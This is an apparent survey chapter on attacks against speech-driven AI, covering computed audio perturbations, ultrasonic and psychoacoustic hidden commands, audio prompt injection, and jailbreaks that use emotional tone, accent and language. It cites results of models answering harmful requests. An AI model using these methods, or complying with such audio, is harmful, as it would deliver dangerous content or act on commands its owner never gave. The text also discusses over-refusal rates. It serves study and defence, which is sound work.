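# Attacks on speech-driven AI through noise, tone of voice, accent and language

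## How speech-driven AI systems hear, and how attacks on them are measured

Speech-driven AI systems answer or act on spoken input. They include the assistants in phones, cars and smart speakers, software that transcribes and summarises meetings, and chat models with a voice mode. Besides the words, the speaker's tone, accent and language can change the output, as can noise in the room or a sound computed to change it. An attacker uses one of these to make the system answer a request it should refuse, carry out a command its owner never gave, or transcribe words that nobody spoke.

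### One request, two designs

Suppose a woman with a Glasgow accent is in a kitchen with the radio on and says, in a flat, irritated voice, "Great, book the six o'clock train." The microphone turns air pressure into a list of numbers. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, three seconds of audio give 48,000 numbers. Each number is the sum of her voice, the kitchen's echo and the radio.

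In a pipeline, or cascade, a speech recogniser first turns these numbers into text. It cuts them into frames of about 20 milliseconds, measures the strength of the frequencies in each frame and searches for the most likely words. A language model then receives only the text, so the irritation is lost and "Great" reads as approval. Much of this loss is deliberate. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) that a recogniser's first stage should ideally keep what identifies the speech sounds and discard the pitch of the voice, the echo of the room and leftover noise. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), developers still use pipelines widely because they can combine separate modules and reuse existing text models.

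Sound can still influence the language model in a pipeline, but only by changing the transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from a quiz. The speaker said "mountie", but the recogniser wrote "Amante". This removed the only clue pointing to Canada, and the language model answered New York instead of Toronto.

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input, directly or through an audio encoder, and answers in text or speech. An end-to-end model does this without first producing a transcript. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts. An encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of speech, converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors. An adapter shortens the sequence and reshapes the vectors to fit the language model, which reads them alongside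 the vectors for any written text. The adapter can be very simple. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) describes one that joins every *k* neighbouring vectors and passes them through a single linear layer. If the encoder produces 50 vectors a second and *k* is 5, the three-second request shrinks from 150 vectors to 30. Developers often leave the encoder and the language model frozen, as *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) notes. A language model that learned to refuse harmful requests in writing then has to apply those refusals to vectors derived from sound.

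The vectors in this example are continuous features, meaning that each number in a vector can take any value. Small differences in the sound appear as small differences in the vector. Other models use discrete audio tokens. They replace each incoming vector with the number of a matching entry in a codebook, a learned list of typical sound vectors. The language model's vocabulary then contains these numbers as well as pieces of words. Some models combine the two.

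Continuous features keep the most detail from the audio. Tone and accent reach the language model, and so do the kitchen echo and the radio, since nothing in the waveform separates them from the words. What discrete tokens keep depends on how the developers built the codebook. *Phonological Tokenizer* (Onda, Futami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acoustic tokens, which hold enough detail to rebuild the sound, from phonetic tokens, which mainly hold linguistic content. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of encoder layer matters most for accent, and that training the encoder for speech recognition substantially reduces accent information. Speaker identity survives better than many researchers had assumed. Researchers disagree about whether prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and speed of speech,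 apart from its words) survives. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) attributes the disagreement to indirect tests, whose results also depend on the training data and the decoder.

A language model can receive a cue without using it. Billa compared end-to-end models with pipelines that contained the same language model behind Whisper, a widely used recogniser. When sorting news stories by topic, the open model Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its matching pipeline (0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa then deleted directions from the models' internal vectors. Deleting the directions that predict text reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every task, but deleting those for pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's accuracy at recognising emotions by only about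 3 points. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, lost 18 points from the same deletion, but this result is hard to interpret because it lost even more when Billa deleted a larger set of random directions.

So some end-to-end models behave much like pipelines on ordinary tasks, but this is weak reassurance about attacks. Billa measured average accuracy on classification, and a cue with little effect on the average answer may still change a borderline decision to refuse. A model's design also limits what an attacker can try. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that the input representation determines whether an attacker can work on the waveform or on tokens, and that evaluators who ignore it can mistake a transcription failure for a failure of the language model.

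### Who attacks, and what they can reach

A user who wants a forbidden answer has the most control. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, note that this attacker chooses the whole input, including the spoken request and any accompanying text. The attempt is a jailbreak if the model answers a request that its training should have made it refuse. The audio can sound as strange as the user likes, because there is no other listener to deceive.

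A third party who supplies a recording controls much less. The victim might upload a music clip, join an online meeting, or run an agent that fetches audio from web pages. The attacker has altered the audio but can't see or change what the victim asks about it, so the alteration has to work with questions the attacker can't predict. It also has to escape the victim's notice. This attack, called audio prompt injection, uses sound from a third party to make a model act on the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. It is possible because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, as when a recorded meeting and a spoken order to summarise it both arrive as audio.

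Another kind of attacker is the bystander, who plays sound near a device. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes voice as a broadcast channel open to anyone who can make a sound within range. The bystander has no file to edit, so the sound must work over the air, after it leaves a loudspeaker, mixes with other sounds and passes through a microphone that the attacker doesn't control. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who cannot touch the victim's device but can buy the same model and study it beforehand, then leave a small loudspeaker near the victim's desk or carry one past.

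Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, attackers can read the model's internal weights and calculate how any change to the sound would change the output. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, so they work by trial and error. They can do either in advance, out of the victim's sight. Many developers publish their models' weights, so a bystander with no access to the victim's phone can have white-box knowledge of the software inside it. An attacker may also prepare a sound on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a closed one.

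### The general form of a perturbation

A perturbation is a change to a sound wave, usually small, that an attacker computes in order to alter a model's output. Write *x* for the original recording, δ for the change, *f* for the system and *y* for the output that the attacker wants. Most attacks of this kind solve some version of one problem:

minimise L( f(x + δ), y ) over δ, subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

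L is the loss, a number that falls as the system assigns a higher probability to *y*. The bound ε limits the size of the change. For a recogniser, *y* is a transcript; for an audio-language model, it could be a reply or a call to an external tool.

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to every sample in the recording. Developers use the same kind of calculation to adjust a model's weights during training. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the recording instead, in many small steps that keep δ within the bound. To make a universal perturbation, which works on many recordings, the attacker looks for a single δ that minimises the total loss over a collection of them. Discrete tokens make these attacks harder because the jump from one codebook entry to another has no slope, but Chen and colleagues got round this by estimating one.

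The bound on a perturbation's size is a proxy for whether people can hear it. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) limited the loudest sample of the change relative to the loudest sample of the recording, and they concede that this may not be a perfect measure of distortion. Schönherr and colleagues used a model of the ear instead. A claim that a perturbation is "small" therefore means little unless readers know how its size was measured and whether anyone listened to the altered recording.

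### Signal-to-noise ratio

The usual way to state the loudness of an added sound is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted sound relative to that of the added sound, in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀ (power of wanted sound / power of added sound)

A sound's power grows with the square of its amplitude, the height of the wave. At 20 dB, the added sound has one hundredth of the power of the wanted sound and one tenth of its amplitude. At 10 dB, it has one tenth of the power and roughly a third of the amplitude. At 0 dB, the two sounds are equally powerful, and below 0 dB the added sound is stronger.

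In one experiment in *Hidden Voice Commands*, a sound meter beside the phones measured the spoken commands at 88 dB and the background noise at 73 dB. This 15 dB difference means the commands had about 32 times the power of the noise. The attacker's command was the signal here, so a higher signal-to-noise ratio helped the attacker. In most work on perturbations, the signal is the original speech and the noise is the sound the attacker adds, so a higher ratio means a quieter attack. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the peak of the change with the peak of the recording, and report a mean of −31 dB, which means the change's peak was about one thirty-fifth as high as the recording's. Because this figure compares peaks rather than average power, it does not convert exactly into a signal-to-noise ratio.

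Billa mixed the babble of many voices into spoken test questions at 0 dB. The pipeline with the larger Whisper model lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tasks, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Billa attributes the difference to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. The babble was not optimised to cause errors, so the result is only weak evidence of how well either design resists a computed perturbation.

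### Word error rate

Word error rate states how badly a transcript has gone wrong:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / number of words spoken

Suppose someone says "turn off the lights", which is four words. If the recogniser returns "turn of the light", it has substituted two of them, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 50%. If a radio is playing and the recogniser returns "turn off the lights and now the weather for Tuesday", all four spoken words are correct, but there are six insertions, so the rate is 6/4, or 150%. The rate has no upper limit, because a recogniser can add any number of words to a short utterance.

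Word error rate counts every word equally, so dropping "not" from a ten-word sentence gives an error rate of only 10%, even though it may reverse the meaning. The rate alone also doesn't show whether an attack succeeded, because that depends on the attacker's goal. Raising it is enough for someone who wants to ruin a transcript, but not for someone who wants the system to output a particular sentence. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted an attack as successful only when the output matched the chosen phrase letter for letter.

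### History: attacks on recognisers and assistants, 2016 to 2018

The following cases involve assistants that predate language models. Most of the methods come from these cases, but the success rates reported in them were measured on old software.

In 2016 Carlini and colleagues distorted voice commands to remove features that people rely on but recognisers do not. They played three commands through loudspeakers to two phones running Google's recogniser. With background noise, the phones correctly interpreted 85% of the normal commands and 60% of the distorted ones. Paid online listeners understood 22% of the distorted wake phrases and 24% of the distorted commands to switch on airplane mode. They understood 94% of the distorted commands to make an emergency call, a higher rate than for the normal version. The phones stopped identifying speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres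 away. With white-box access to a recogniser, the same team made commands that listeners could not understand at all.

Undistorted speech from televisions has set off home assistants. In January 2017 a San Diego news presenter repeated a sentence about a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, Amazon's assistant. Fortune (2017) relayed the station's account that viewers' devices had then placed orders. Snopes found no confirmed order that resulted from the broadcast, and Amazon told the site that a purchase needed a spoken "yes" after the request. The broadcast may well have activated some devices, but there is no good evidence that they placed orders.

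Three months later, Burger King triggered viewers' devices on purpose. Kell (2017), in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, describes an advertisement in which an actor speaks the wake phrase of the Google Home speaker and asks it about a hamburger. The device soon stopped responding to the advertisement. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017), the company then aired versions with the same words but slightly altered sound, and claimed that these got past the block.

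DolphinAttack, also from 2017, used commands that people cannot hear. Zhang and colleagues shifted a voice signal *m(t)* up to an ultrasonic frequency, above 20 kHz, by using it to vary the strength of a tone. A perfect microphone circuit would filter the result out. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so that their output contains a small amount of the input squared:

output = A × input + B × input²

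The input is (1 + m(t)) times an ultrasonic cosine. Squaring it produces more ultrasound, which the device's filter removes, plus a low-frequency part proportional to (1 + m(t))² = 1 + 2m(t) + m(t)². The 2m(t) term is the original voice, now at audible frequencies inside the device, although no audible sound crossed the room. The team tested seven recognisers on 16 kinds of device, and used the attacks to start a video call on an iPhone and change the navigation in an Audi. Each attack worked on at least one system, though not necessarily on all of them. The flaw is in the hardware that handles the sound before it reaches the recogniser, so better speech recognition would not have removed it.

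Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack was the first in this series to solve the optimisation problem for a complete modern recogniser, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings, and in every case found a perturbation that made DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly. The attack could also start from music instead of speech, or make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. The conditions favoured the attackers, who had white-box access, spent about an hour of computing on a single example, and fed the audio in as a file instead of playing it through the air.

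Their limit on loudness did not account for how hearing works. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, which is called frequency masking; *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) gives the example of a television that drowns out crickets. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard sound that listeners would miss anyway. Schönherr and colleagues took the hearing thresholds from MP3 and confined their changes, as far as possible, to the parts of a recording where louder sound covers them. They got their chosen transcript in up to 98% of cases on Kaldi, a recogniser toolkit then common in research and used in some products. In a listening test, people transcribed the original words and none of the hidden ones. Schönherr and colleagues also had white-box access and fed the sound directly into the recogniser, so the result does not show whether the attack works when the sound is played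 in a room.

### From command lists to language models

All these attacks tried to make the system produce a particular piece of text, and the effect of that text depended on the device. Zhang and colleagues describe assistants whose acceptable commands were "system dependent and defined beforehand", such as placing a call, sending a message or opening a web page. These commands could do real harm, but an owner could in principle read the list and require confirmation for the dangerous ones.

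A language model has no such list and responds to any wording. Its reply can be anything from a false summary to a series of tool calls that searches, downloads a file and sends an email. Chen and colleagues also note that the attacker has to steer an open-ended answer, whereas older attacks pushed a recogniser from one transcript to another, and that the model's input mixes material from several sources, of which a third party may control only one. The third party therefore has a harder task than Carlini and Wagner, who controlled everything that DeepSpeech received. Language models also made the user a potential attacker. Earlier assistants could only set timers and place calls, so they had no forbidden knowledge for a user to extract by jailbreaking.

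Measurement had to change as well, because deciding whether a free answer is harmful takes more judgment than checking whether two strings of text match. Researchers usually use a judge model, a second language model that reads each answer and labels it. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate for jailbreaks as the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the answer unsafe. For prompt injection, it is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The paper pairs this rate with the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

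Even without an attack, models give some unsafe answers and refuse some harmless requests. Feng and colleagues read 100 harmful requests to ten open models in a synthetic voice, with no attack, and the judge found 7.1% of the answers unsafe. The same models refused 17.1% of harmless requests. An attack success rate of 10% on those models would therefore be only 2.9 percentage points above the rate for plain speech. The attack success rate also depends on the judge and on the number of attempts. If a request counts as broken when any one of many attempts succeeds, the rate will be higher than for a single attempt on the same model.

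## Emotion, urgency and speaking style

People can make the same request calmly, angrily or in a panic. If an audio-language model refuses the calm version but answers the angry one, a user can jailbreak it by changing tone, without access to its weights or specially computed audio. A user who is upset could also get an unsafe answer by accident.

The effect of tone is hard to test because emotion usually changes the words along with the voice. A frightened caller speaks faster but also adds pleas and explanations. Tone has an effect if the model's answer changes when the same words are delivered differently. An effect of wording would also appear in a typed request, and a filter that checks transcripts might catch it. The filter can't catch an effect of tone, because the angry and calm versions of a request have identical transcripts.

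### One speaker, six emotions

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, kept both the words and the speaker fixed. They used a speech synthesiser to read 520 harmful written requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, in a neutral voice and with anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. They produced each of the five emotions at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings including the neutral ones. At least three people listened to every clip, and the team remade any clip whose emotion or intensity the listeners disagreed about.

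The team gave the recordings to eight open models and two versions of Google's Gemini. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting one as unsafe if it followed the request and contained harmful information. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The last three columns cover only the emotion with the highest average rate for each model.

| Model | Typed request | Neutral voice | Emotion with highest rate | Low | Medium | High |
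| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31 | 1.54 | sadness | 2.31 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96 | 0.19 | sadness | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88 | 0.38 | fear | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65 | 34.23 | happiness | 34.62 | 29.04 | 32.88 |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46 | 72.88 | disgust | 88.08 | 72.31 | 82.69 |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19 | 64.04 | anger | 70.96 | 74.23 | 70.19 |
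| SpeechGPT | 19.04 | 17.50 | sadness | 15.58 | 17.69 | 15.77 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 3.27 | anger | 3.46 | 3.65 | 16.92 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 2.12 | 1.73 | disgust | 2.69 | 3.27 | 3.46 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.35 | 3.08 | disgust | 3.27 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave more unsafe answers to the neutral voice than they did, on average, to any emotion. In the safest models, the differences amounted to only a few answers. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, gave one unsafe answer to the 520 neutral recordings and two to the sad ones at each intensity. MiniCPM-o-2.6 is the clearest case of tone making a fairly safe model much less safe. It gave 17 unsafe answers to the neutral recordings and 88 to the very angry ones.

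This study is best known for claiming that moderate emotion does more harm than strong emotion. Feng and colleagues write that most models reached their highest unsafe rate at medium intensity, but their figures show this for only five of the ten. Two peaked at low intensity, two peaked at high, and Qwen2.5-Omni did not change. If each model's peak fell at random on one of the three levels, at least five of the nine models that varied would peak at medium about one time in seven. One of the five, DeSTA2.5-Audio, gave only one more unsafe answer at medium intensity than at low (seven against six). The two models that varied most contradict the claim, as MiniCPM-o-2.6 was far worse at high intensity and SALMONN 13B was safest at medium. Gemini-2.0-flash supports the claim better, with 32 unsafe answers at medium, 26 at high and 17 at low. The data do show that stronger emotion isn't reliably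 more dangerous, so a tester who tries only shouting and sobbing could miss a model's weak point.

### StyleBreak: words, emotion and speaker

Feng and colleagues varied only the emotion in the voice. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also varied the emotional wording of the request and the speaker's age and gender. It tested 200 AdvBench requests on four open models, at first changing one attribute at a time. A trained classifier labelled whether each answer complied with the harmful request.

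For the wording test, GPT-4 rewrote the requests as a sad, angry or otherwise emotional person might put them. This raised the attack success rate on every model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the most resistant, the rate rose from zero to an average of 9.1%. For the voice test, the synthesiser read the original words with emotion, and success rose by about 9 points on average across the models. Ultravox reacted much more strongly to an emotional voice than to emotional wording, by an average of 21.6 points. Li and colleagues think this is because Ultravox handles emotion-related tasks better than the other models. So although Billa found that Ultravox closely matched a pipeline when sorting news stories, that match may not carry over to refusals.

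Age and gender also affected success rates when the wording stayed the same. The success rate was 13.3 percentage points higher for attacks in elderly voices than in children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for men's voices than women's. Li and colleagues suggest that the models are better at resisting attacks in high-pitched voices. A simpler explanation is that the models understand children less well, and can't answer a harmful request they don't understand. The synthesiser also imitated reference recordings drawn at random for each style, so changing the emotion may also have changed the speaker. The design of Feng and colleagues' study ruled out this problem.

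Seven emotions, five age groups and two genders make 70 styles. Trying them all would take 70 attempts per request, and the most effective style varies by request. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict a promising style from the text of the request, rewarding it when the target model complied. They tested it on 50 new requests with three attempts each. The next table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, as each part of the attack is added.

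| Version of the attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original request, read aloud | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| With emotional rewording | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| With rewording and varied voices | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| With rewording, voices and learned choice of style | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 |

The learned choice of style added about 13 points on each of the two Qwen models but under 3 on the others. On MERaLiON, rewording and varied voices had already produced nearly all of the gain. The network's choice of emotion set both the rewording and the voice, so its gains can't be attributed to tone alone. Ultravox almost never refused, but the attack's success rate on it stayed low because it often agreed to help and then gave little harmful content.

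Li and colleagues also added their styles to three existing jailbreaks. Average success rose for each, though on MERaLiON the success rate of one attack fell from 52.8% to 47.9%. The network trained on Qwen2-Audio also worked on GPT-4o without retraining, raising success rates by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points depending on the underlying attack.

### Authoritative, urgent and soothing delivery

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew on research on human persuasion to reason that a model trained on human speech may have learned to comply with a confident or kindly speaker. They told a speech synthesiser to use five styles: authoritative (low and steady), urgent (fast and clipped), soothing (calm and emotionally warm), friendly, and playful. GPT-4o judged the answers of GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni.

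Yu and colleagues added the styles to jailbreaks that already worked. One of these, AdvWave, has a black-box version in which a language model rewords the request over many rounds before a synthesiser reads it out. They gave the original and their styled version 30 rounds each. On the 300 requests of JailbreakBench, another standard collection, styling raised the success rate against GPT-4o Realtime from 87.00% to 96.33%, a gain of 28 requests. Across three models and three collections of requests, the styled version had a higher success rate in eight of nine comparisons, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. In the ninth, on Qwen2.5-Omni, its success rate was 7 points lower.

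These results do not isolate the effect of tone. Both versions kept rewording the request, so the wording that finally worked may have differed between them. The original also used one standard voice throughout, while the styled version carried forward the best-scoring style from each round. That selection would help even if no style were better than the standard voice on average.

The paper's other main experiment comes closer to isolating tone. It used DeepInception, a written jailbreak that wraps a request in a story within a story, and had the synthesiser read the same text neutrally and in each of the five styles. Averaged over the three collections, GPT-4o Realtime gave harmful answers to 48.1% of the neutral readings and to between 53.6% and 56.7% of the styled ones. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 61.5% to between 74.4% and 76.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate stayed close to the neutral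 87.3%, and three of the five styles drew slightly fewer harmful answers than the neutral voice. The instructions for some styles also asked for a different accent, so tone was not the only difference between the readings.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. Qwen2.5-Omni answers 56% of neutral AdvBench readings in one table and 80% in another, apparently for the same test. If the baseline is 80%, the authoritative voice, at 79%, gained nothing. In the second table, the results labeled "authoritative" match each model's best result across the five styles. The main comparison has no style called "urgent" and lists "assertive clarity" instead, so it is unclear how well urgency worked.

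When Yu and colleagues made harmful requests directly, without the story, tone had almost no effect. GPT-4o complied with 5% of the typed requests and 6% of the spoken ones, whether the voice was plain or authoritative. On JailbreakBench, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On these models, tone sometimes strengthened a jailbreak that already worked because of its wording, but it did little by itself.

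### How much is tone alone?

A study can attribute a result to tone only if the words are the same in both conditions. Feng and colleagues kept the words the same throughout. Li and colleagues did so when they varied one attribute of the voice, but their full attack changes both the words and the voice. Yu and colleagues did so in the story experiment but not in the comparison with AdvWave.

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) had one synthetic voice read 95 harmful requests in neutral, panicked, angry, fast and whispered styles, and equalised the loudness. A sixth, commanding style needed a different voice, so they analysed it separately. With one attempt per reading, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of the neutral readings, 38 of the panicked ones, 35 of the angry ones and 32 of the fast ones.

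They also tested emotional wording and an emotional voice separately and together. Emotional words in a flat voice succeeded on 11 requests, neutral words in an emotional voice on 44, and the two together on 48. These counts suggest that the voice matters more than the words, but the 44 may overstate the voice's effect. It is higher than the count for any single emotion and equals the number of requests that at least one of the six styles broke, so the emotional voice may have had six tries where the neutral condition had one. The comparison of 38 with 4 is safer, and the difference is still very large.

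Qian and Li's rate of 40% with a panicked voice is also hard to reconcile with the results of Feng and colleagues, who tested the same model. They found that Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to about 1.5% of fearful requests, and no emotion they tested at separate intensities exceeded 3.5%. A lenient judge is an unlikely explanation, because Qian and Li required two of three automated judges to agree and the answer to contain a substantial amount of harmful text. Both teams found similarly low rates with neutral readings, so their results differ only for emotional ones. The teams used different speech synthesisers and samples of requests. Feng and colleagues had people reject clips that sounded unnatural, whereas Qian and Li checked theirs mainly with acoustic measurements and transcripts. Until someone runs both sets of recordings through the same model with the same judge, the effect of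 tone on Qwen2-Audio could be from about one percentage point to more than 30.

GPT-4o was more resistant. Trying six speaking styles succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%), compared with about 2% for a single neutral reading. Some of that difference comes from the five extra attempts.

### Rival explanations

A model trained to refuse harmful requests only in writing may refuse them less reliably in speech. In data from Feng and colleagues, six models gave more unsafe answers to spoken requests than to written ones, but the other four gave fewer. Li and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of three models and found that harmful and harmless questions lay further apart in writing than in speech, where they often overlapped. Such plots can mislead because they reduce a great many dimensions to two. Text-only safety training could plausibly explain a gap between speech and writing.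 It doesn't explain why panicked requests should succeed more often than calm ones, since both are spoken, unless panicked speech also produces vectors further from those of the written request.

That could happen if the synthetic voices were odd. A synthesiser instructed to sound panicked may produce sounds that are rare in human speech and in the model's training data, and the model may react to the oddness. The fast readings fit this explanation, because Qian and Li intended no emotion in them, yet they worked nearly as often as the angry ones. The contrast between the two Qwen2-Audio results fits as well, because the team that removed unnatural clips found the small effect. The best test would use human speakers, but the existing tests of this kind are too small to rule anything out. Yu and colleagues recorded people reading 20 of their story prompts, and an authoritative delivery succeeded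 on two more prompts than a plain one with each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Yu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models learn to defer to a speaker who sounds confident or caring. If so, a commanding voice should beat a casual one, but on GPT-4o Realtime the playful style averaged 56.7% and the authoritative style 54.2%. Deference should also appear when a speaker makes a harmful request outright, and it didn't. If friendliness also persuades, so that every style is persuasive, the results look the same as they would if the neutral reading were just a poor baseline.

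Tests on harmless or ordinary speech also don't show that emotion makes models more lenient in general. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models refuse requests that only sound harmful. With the words fixed, Gemini-2.5 refused 65.8% of them in a neutral voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. Qwen3-Omni refused less often in the emotional voices, with 49.8% for neutral, 45.5% for fearful and 44.5% for happy. In *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of long spoken role-play, changing only the user's emotion changed the safety score by 4.5 points, and the happy voice gave the best score.

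Delivery may also affect how well a model processes the words, apart from any effect on whether it refuses. Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of failed spoken attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni were refusals. In the rest, the model broke off early, repeated itself endlessly or did both. A speaking style that only helped such a model finish its sentences would raise the attack success rate, and could be mistaken for one that made the model less likely to refuse.

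### SMACK: changing the transcript through prosody

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an older attack, shows that changing only the delivery of speech can make a speech recogniser transcribe a different sentence from the one people hear. It altered the prosody of the speech, such as its pitch and the length of its syllables, whereas earlier attacks of this kind added a faint noise. The targets were speech recognisers, so no refusals were involved.

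The attackers had black-box access, meaning they saw only the transcripts. A speech generator took the original recording and a list of numbers that controlled the prosody of the new speech. The attack tried many lists, kept and recombined the better ones, and then refined the best in small steps. A list scored well if the speech still seemed natural and its transcript was close to the target sentence in both sound and spelling. Comparing sounds helped because recognisers more easily confuse words that are pronounced alike.

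Across five speech recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company iFlytek, the attack produced the exact target sentence in 84.9% of cases, with about 1,150 queries for each success. Most of the 168 people in a listening study found its audio more natural than that of two noise-based attacks. When played over the air, the recordings worked 57% of the time at half a metre and 30% at two metres.

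*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) later tested samples made for Google's recogniser. Some also worked on other commercial systems, and some briefly fooled Samsung's assistant Bixby. The survey also notes that anyone in the room can hear the malicious recording, because it has to resemble an ordinary spoken sentence. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) flagged about 96% of successful SMACK recordings by using copies of the recogniser saved at different stages of its training, which only the recogniser's developer is likely to have.

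SMACK found its prosody by search, and the result did not need to sound angry or afraid. It still points to a possible weakness in the emotion studies' controls, because a model may recognize different words in different versions of a fixed script even though people hear the same ones. Qian and Li dropped requests whose transcripts were wrong, but they still list remaining differences in recognition as a possible influence on their results.

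### Urgency and voice agents that use tools

Voice agents now book appointments, move money and send help, so an urgent tone could change an action as well as an answer. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 such systems with honest callers. In each of 183 scenarios, the words stayed the same but the sound changed, and this changed the action the agent should take. In one, a caller's report of water everywhere calls for an insurance claim if the voice is calm and an emergency response if it is panicked. A program checked the agent's tool call against the correct one, so the test needed no judge model.

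The agents mostly followed the words. When the audio called for a protective action, they carried out the routine request 41% of the time. When nothing in the audio was alarming, they took an unneeded protective action 12% of the time. A pipeline that read only the transcript made these errors on 58% and 15% of calls, respectively. The agents responded to loud distress more often than to quiet distress. When the four best systems correctly identified the speaker's feeling, they still took the routine action in 6% of cases of panic, gasping and similar alarm, and in 52% of cases of confusion, resignation and other quiet states. Nearly every system recognised the panic about the water and acted on it. Of the 23 systems that recognised the fear in a whispered request for a hotel porter, 20 just sent the porter.

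These recordings were also synthetic, and people had rated only a minority of them. For the rest, Mangla relied on a model to confirm that the intended cue was audible, but that model agreed with human listeners on only a third of 61 clips. Mangla also chose the comparison of alarm with quiet states after seeing the data.

The callers in Mangla's scenarios were not faking their emotions, and the right response to panic was usually more help or more caution. An attacker would fake panic to get an agent to skip an identity check or release a payment. One result is still directly relevant to that attack. The four best systems did much better than the transcript-only pipeline on emotional calls when their instructions covered how to respond to the caller's state, but no better when the instructions left this out. If a company writes a rule letting distressed callers skip a step, its agent is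 therefore likely to follow the rule even when the caller is only acting.

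## The Multi-AudioJail experiment on accents and languages

A user can also try to jailbreak a model by translating a request or choosing a voice with a different accent. In the Multi-AudioJail experiment, reported in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested this with 102,720 recordings, most of which they also distorted with effects such as echo. Some of these distortions raised the attack success rate far more than language or accent did.

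### Voices and sound effects

The experiment started with the 520 requests in AdvBench, which the study of six emotions also used. Translation software turned the English text into French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and a synthesiser converted all six versions to speech.

For the accent tests, the synthesiser read 400 of the requests in English. The accents that Roh and colleagues call natural came from voices trained on the English of Australia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore and South Africa. The accents they call synthetic came from voices trained on another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, and then used to read English text. Both kinds of voice were computer-generated.

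Every recording also has five distorted versions, three of which add reverberation, the overlapping reflections that follow a sound in an enclosed space. The software starts with a recording of how a space responds to a single click. It places a copy of that response at every instant of the speech, scales each copy by the speech's amplitude at that instant, and adds the copies together, which blurs each syllable into the next. The team used the responses of an ordinary room, a railway setting and a Teisco guitar, though no one could speak inside the guitar.

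The echo effect adds one quieter copy of the speech a fraction of a second later. The whisper effect lowers the volume, removes high frequencies and adds a faint hiss. Unlike a real whisper, the result still contains the sound of vibrating vocal cords. The published code then scales the sound back up to full volume, which leaves muffled speech with some hiss. None of the five effects is a perturbation in the sense used so far, because nobody computed them to change a particular model's output.

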